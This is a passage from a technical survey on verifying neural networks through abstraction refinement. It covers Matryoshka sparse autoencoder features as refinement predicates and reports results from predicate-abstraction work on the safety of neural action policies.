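Refinement works best if the verifier tries broad distinctions before narrow ones. Feature splitting in larger dictionaries seems to offer such an order, but the verifier should keep the old features when it adds the new ones, because switching to a larger dictionary is not necessarily a refinement. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature that is on for t > 0, and a larger one has features for t > 0.2 and t > 3 instead. Both of the larger dictionary's features are off at t = 0.1 and at t = −1, so the two points belong to the same cell. After the switch, a proof that depends on the sign of t fails, even though there are more predicates.

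Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, build the order into a single dictionary. Training divides the features into nested groups, each of which contains the one before. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes, the first p features must reconstruct the activation without the rest,

âₚ = b + z₁D₁ + … + zₚDₚ

for several values of p at once. The earliest features can't rely on later ones to fill in details, so they tend to represent general patterns, and the later ones specialise.

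*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a toy experiment, modelled on that of Chanin and colleagues, with general "parent" features and specific "child" features. The standard autoencoder again showed absorption, but the nested one did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B also had much less absorption and feature splitting than other types. According to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), nested autoencoders reconstruct activations only slightly less accurately than standard ones.

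The reduction in absorption helps a verifier because it can eliminate cells. If a child feature is never on without its parent, a parent and five children have at most 33 combinations instead of 64, and only seven if no two children can be on together. Training does not guarantee this, but the verifier can check each parent-child pair by using a linear program to search for an activation in the region where the child is on and the parent is off. If there is none, the verifier never has to split on the child when the parent is off.

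Any ordering of a fixed dictionary produces a sequence of finer and finer abstractions, because adding a predicate can only divide existing cells. A nested dictionary also gives a reason, based on reconstruction, to expect that the early features are worth trying first, but a property may depend on a rare, specific feature near the end of the order. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also cautions that features within a group can be redundant or mix several concepts, and that the same features may not recur in another training run.

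A coarse level is safer if it over-approximates the real network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses this approach to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine an image's classification, however the other pixels change within a given limit. The method first merges neurons that behave alike and adds bounds for the error, so any set of pixels that suffices for the small network provably suffices for the original. It then enlarges the network step by step, and the set of pixels shrinks. Everything proved at a coarse level remains true at the finer ones. The first p features of a nested dictionary give this guarantee only if the verifier splits on the original activation. If it replaces the activation with âₚ, it needs a separate error set for every p.

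### Predicate abstraction for neural policies

The closest fully tested method uses predicates about a network's surroundings. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) studies policies, which are networks that repeatedly observe a system's state and choose the next action. The method checks whether a policy can ever lead from a permitted start to an unsafe state.

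The state consists of integers such as the position of a truck, and each predicate compares one of them with a constant, as in "position ≥ 3". To decide whether one abstract state can lead to another, a solver searches for a concrete state in the first where the network would choose an action that leads into the second. The method, called policy predicate abstraction, uses this check to explore every abstract state reachable from the start. If no unsafe abstract state is reachable, the policy is safe.

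They trained networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on four planning problems and supplied the predicates by hand, adding more until the abstraction distinguished every state.

| Problem | Unsafe state | What the method proved |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | The car has hit a wall | Nothing until the predicates distinguished every state |
| Blocksworld, 6 or 8 blocks | Too many blocks are on the table | All starts safe, once the predicates captured everything except the costs of moves |
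| 8-puzzle | Tiles are in forbidden positions | 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starts safe |
| Transport | An overloaded truck is on a bridge | No safety result reported; a rival method found unsafe paths for two of three networks |

In Blocksworld, a good abstraction let the proof ignore the costs completely. Listing every state ran out of memory on all the problems except Racetrack, where it took less than a second. With many predicates, analysing the system together with the network took less time than analysing the system alone, because the network's policy chooses only some of the possible actions and so reaches fewer states.

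The number of abstract states grew exponentially as predicates were added for the system alone, and choosing predicates by hand takes effort. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists two important limitations: the need to choose predicates and the need for a formal model of the whole problem. The group then automated the choice of predicates with a refinement loop that starts with none.

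In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain that an abstract path can be spurious because the network chooses a different action from the one the path requires, even if the required step is possible in the system. This problem does not arise in ordinary programs. The loop then compares two states in the same abstract state, one where the network chooses the required action and a reachable one where it does not, and adds predicates that tell them apart. The original version added one for every variable whose value differs, such as "position ≤ 3" if the position is 3 in one state and 7 in the other. This is guaranteed to remove the spurious path after finitely many rounds.

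Many of these variables may be irrelevant to the network's choice. The 2023 paper uses Marabou to find variables that can move part of the way from one state towards the other without changing the action, and adds predicates only for the rest. A binary search finds the smallest movement at which some variable becomes relevant. The paper also tests three places for the boundary: at the state where the network chooses the required action, halfway between the two states, and at a distance based on that smallest movement.

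The loop proved 15 of 18 policies safe and one unsafe, and no version finished the other two within 12 hours. Versions with the new selection of variables were fastest on 7 of the 16 solved problems, versions that used all the variables on 5, versions that selected only the most sensitive variable on 3, and the version that chose variables and boundaries at random on 1. On 9 problems, every version, including the random one, had an average time of the same order of magnitude as the best. Placing the boundary at the original state worked better overall than the two alternatives.

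The careful selection reduced the number of predicates added because of the network's choices, from 18 to 10 on one six-block puzzle. But the loop then added more predicates for other reasons, and the total stayed at 38. Across all the solved problems, the final sets contained between 19 and 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that their problems are too small to show a difference between the versions. The result is still a reason for caution about learned features, because predicates that reflect what a network responds to did not reliably beat random ones even when the variables had clear meanings.

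No later work appears to replace these predicates with conditions on activations. In principle, the layers of a network could take the place of time steps, with features at each layer as the predicates. Each solver query would then involve one layer instead of the whole network. But each step between abstract states discards every relation between activations that the chosen features do not capture, so the smaller queries would probably produce more false alarms.
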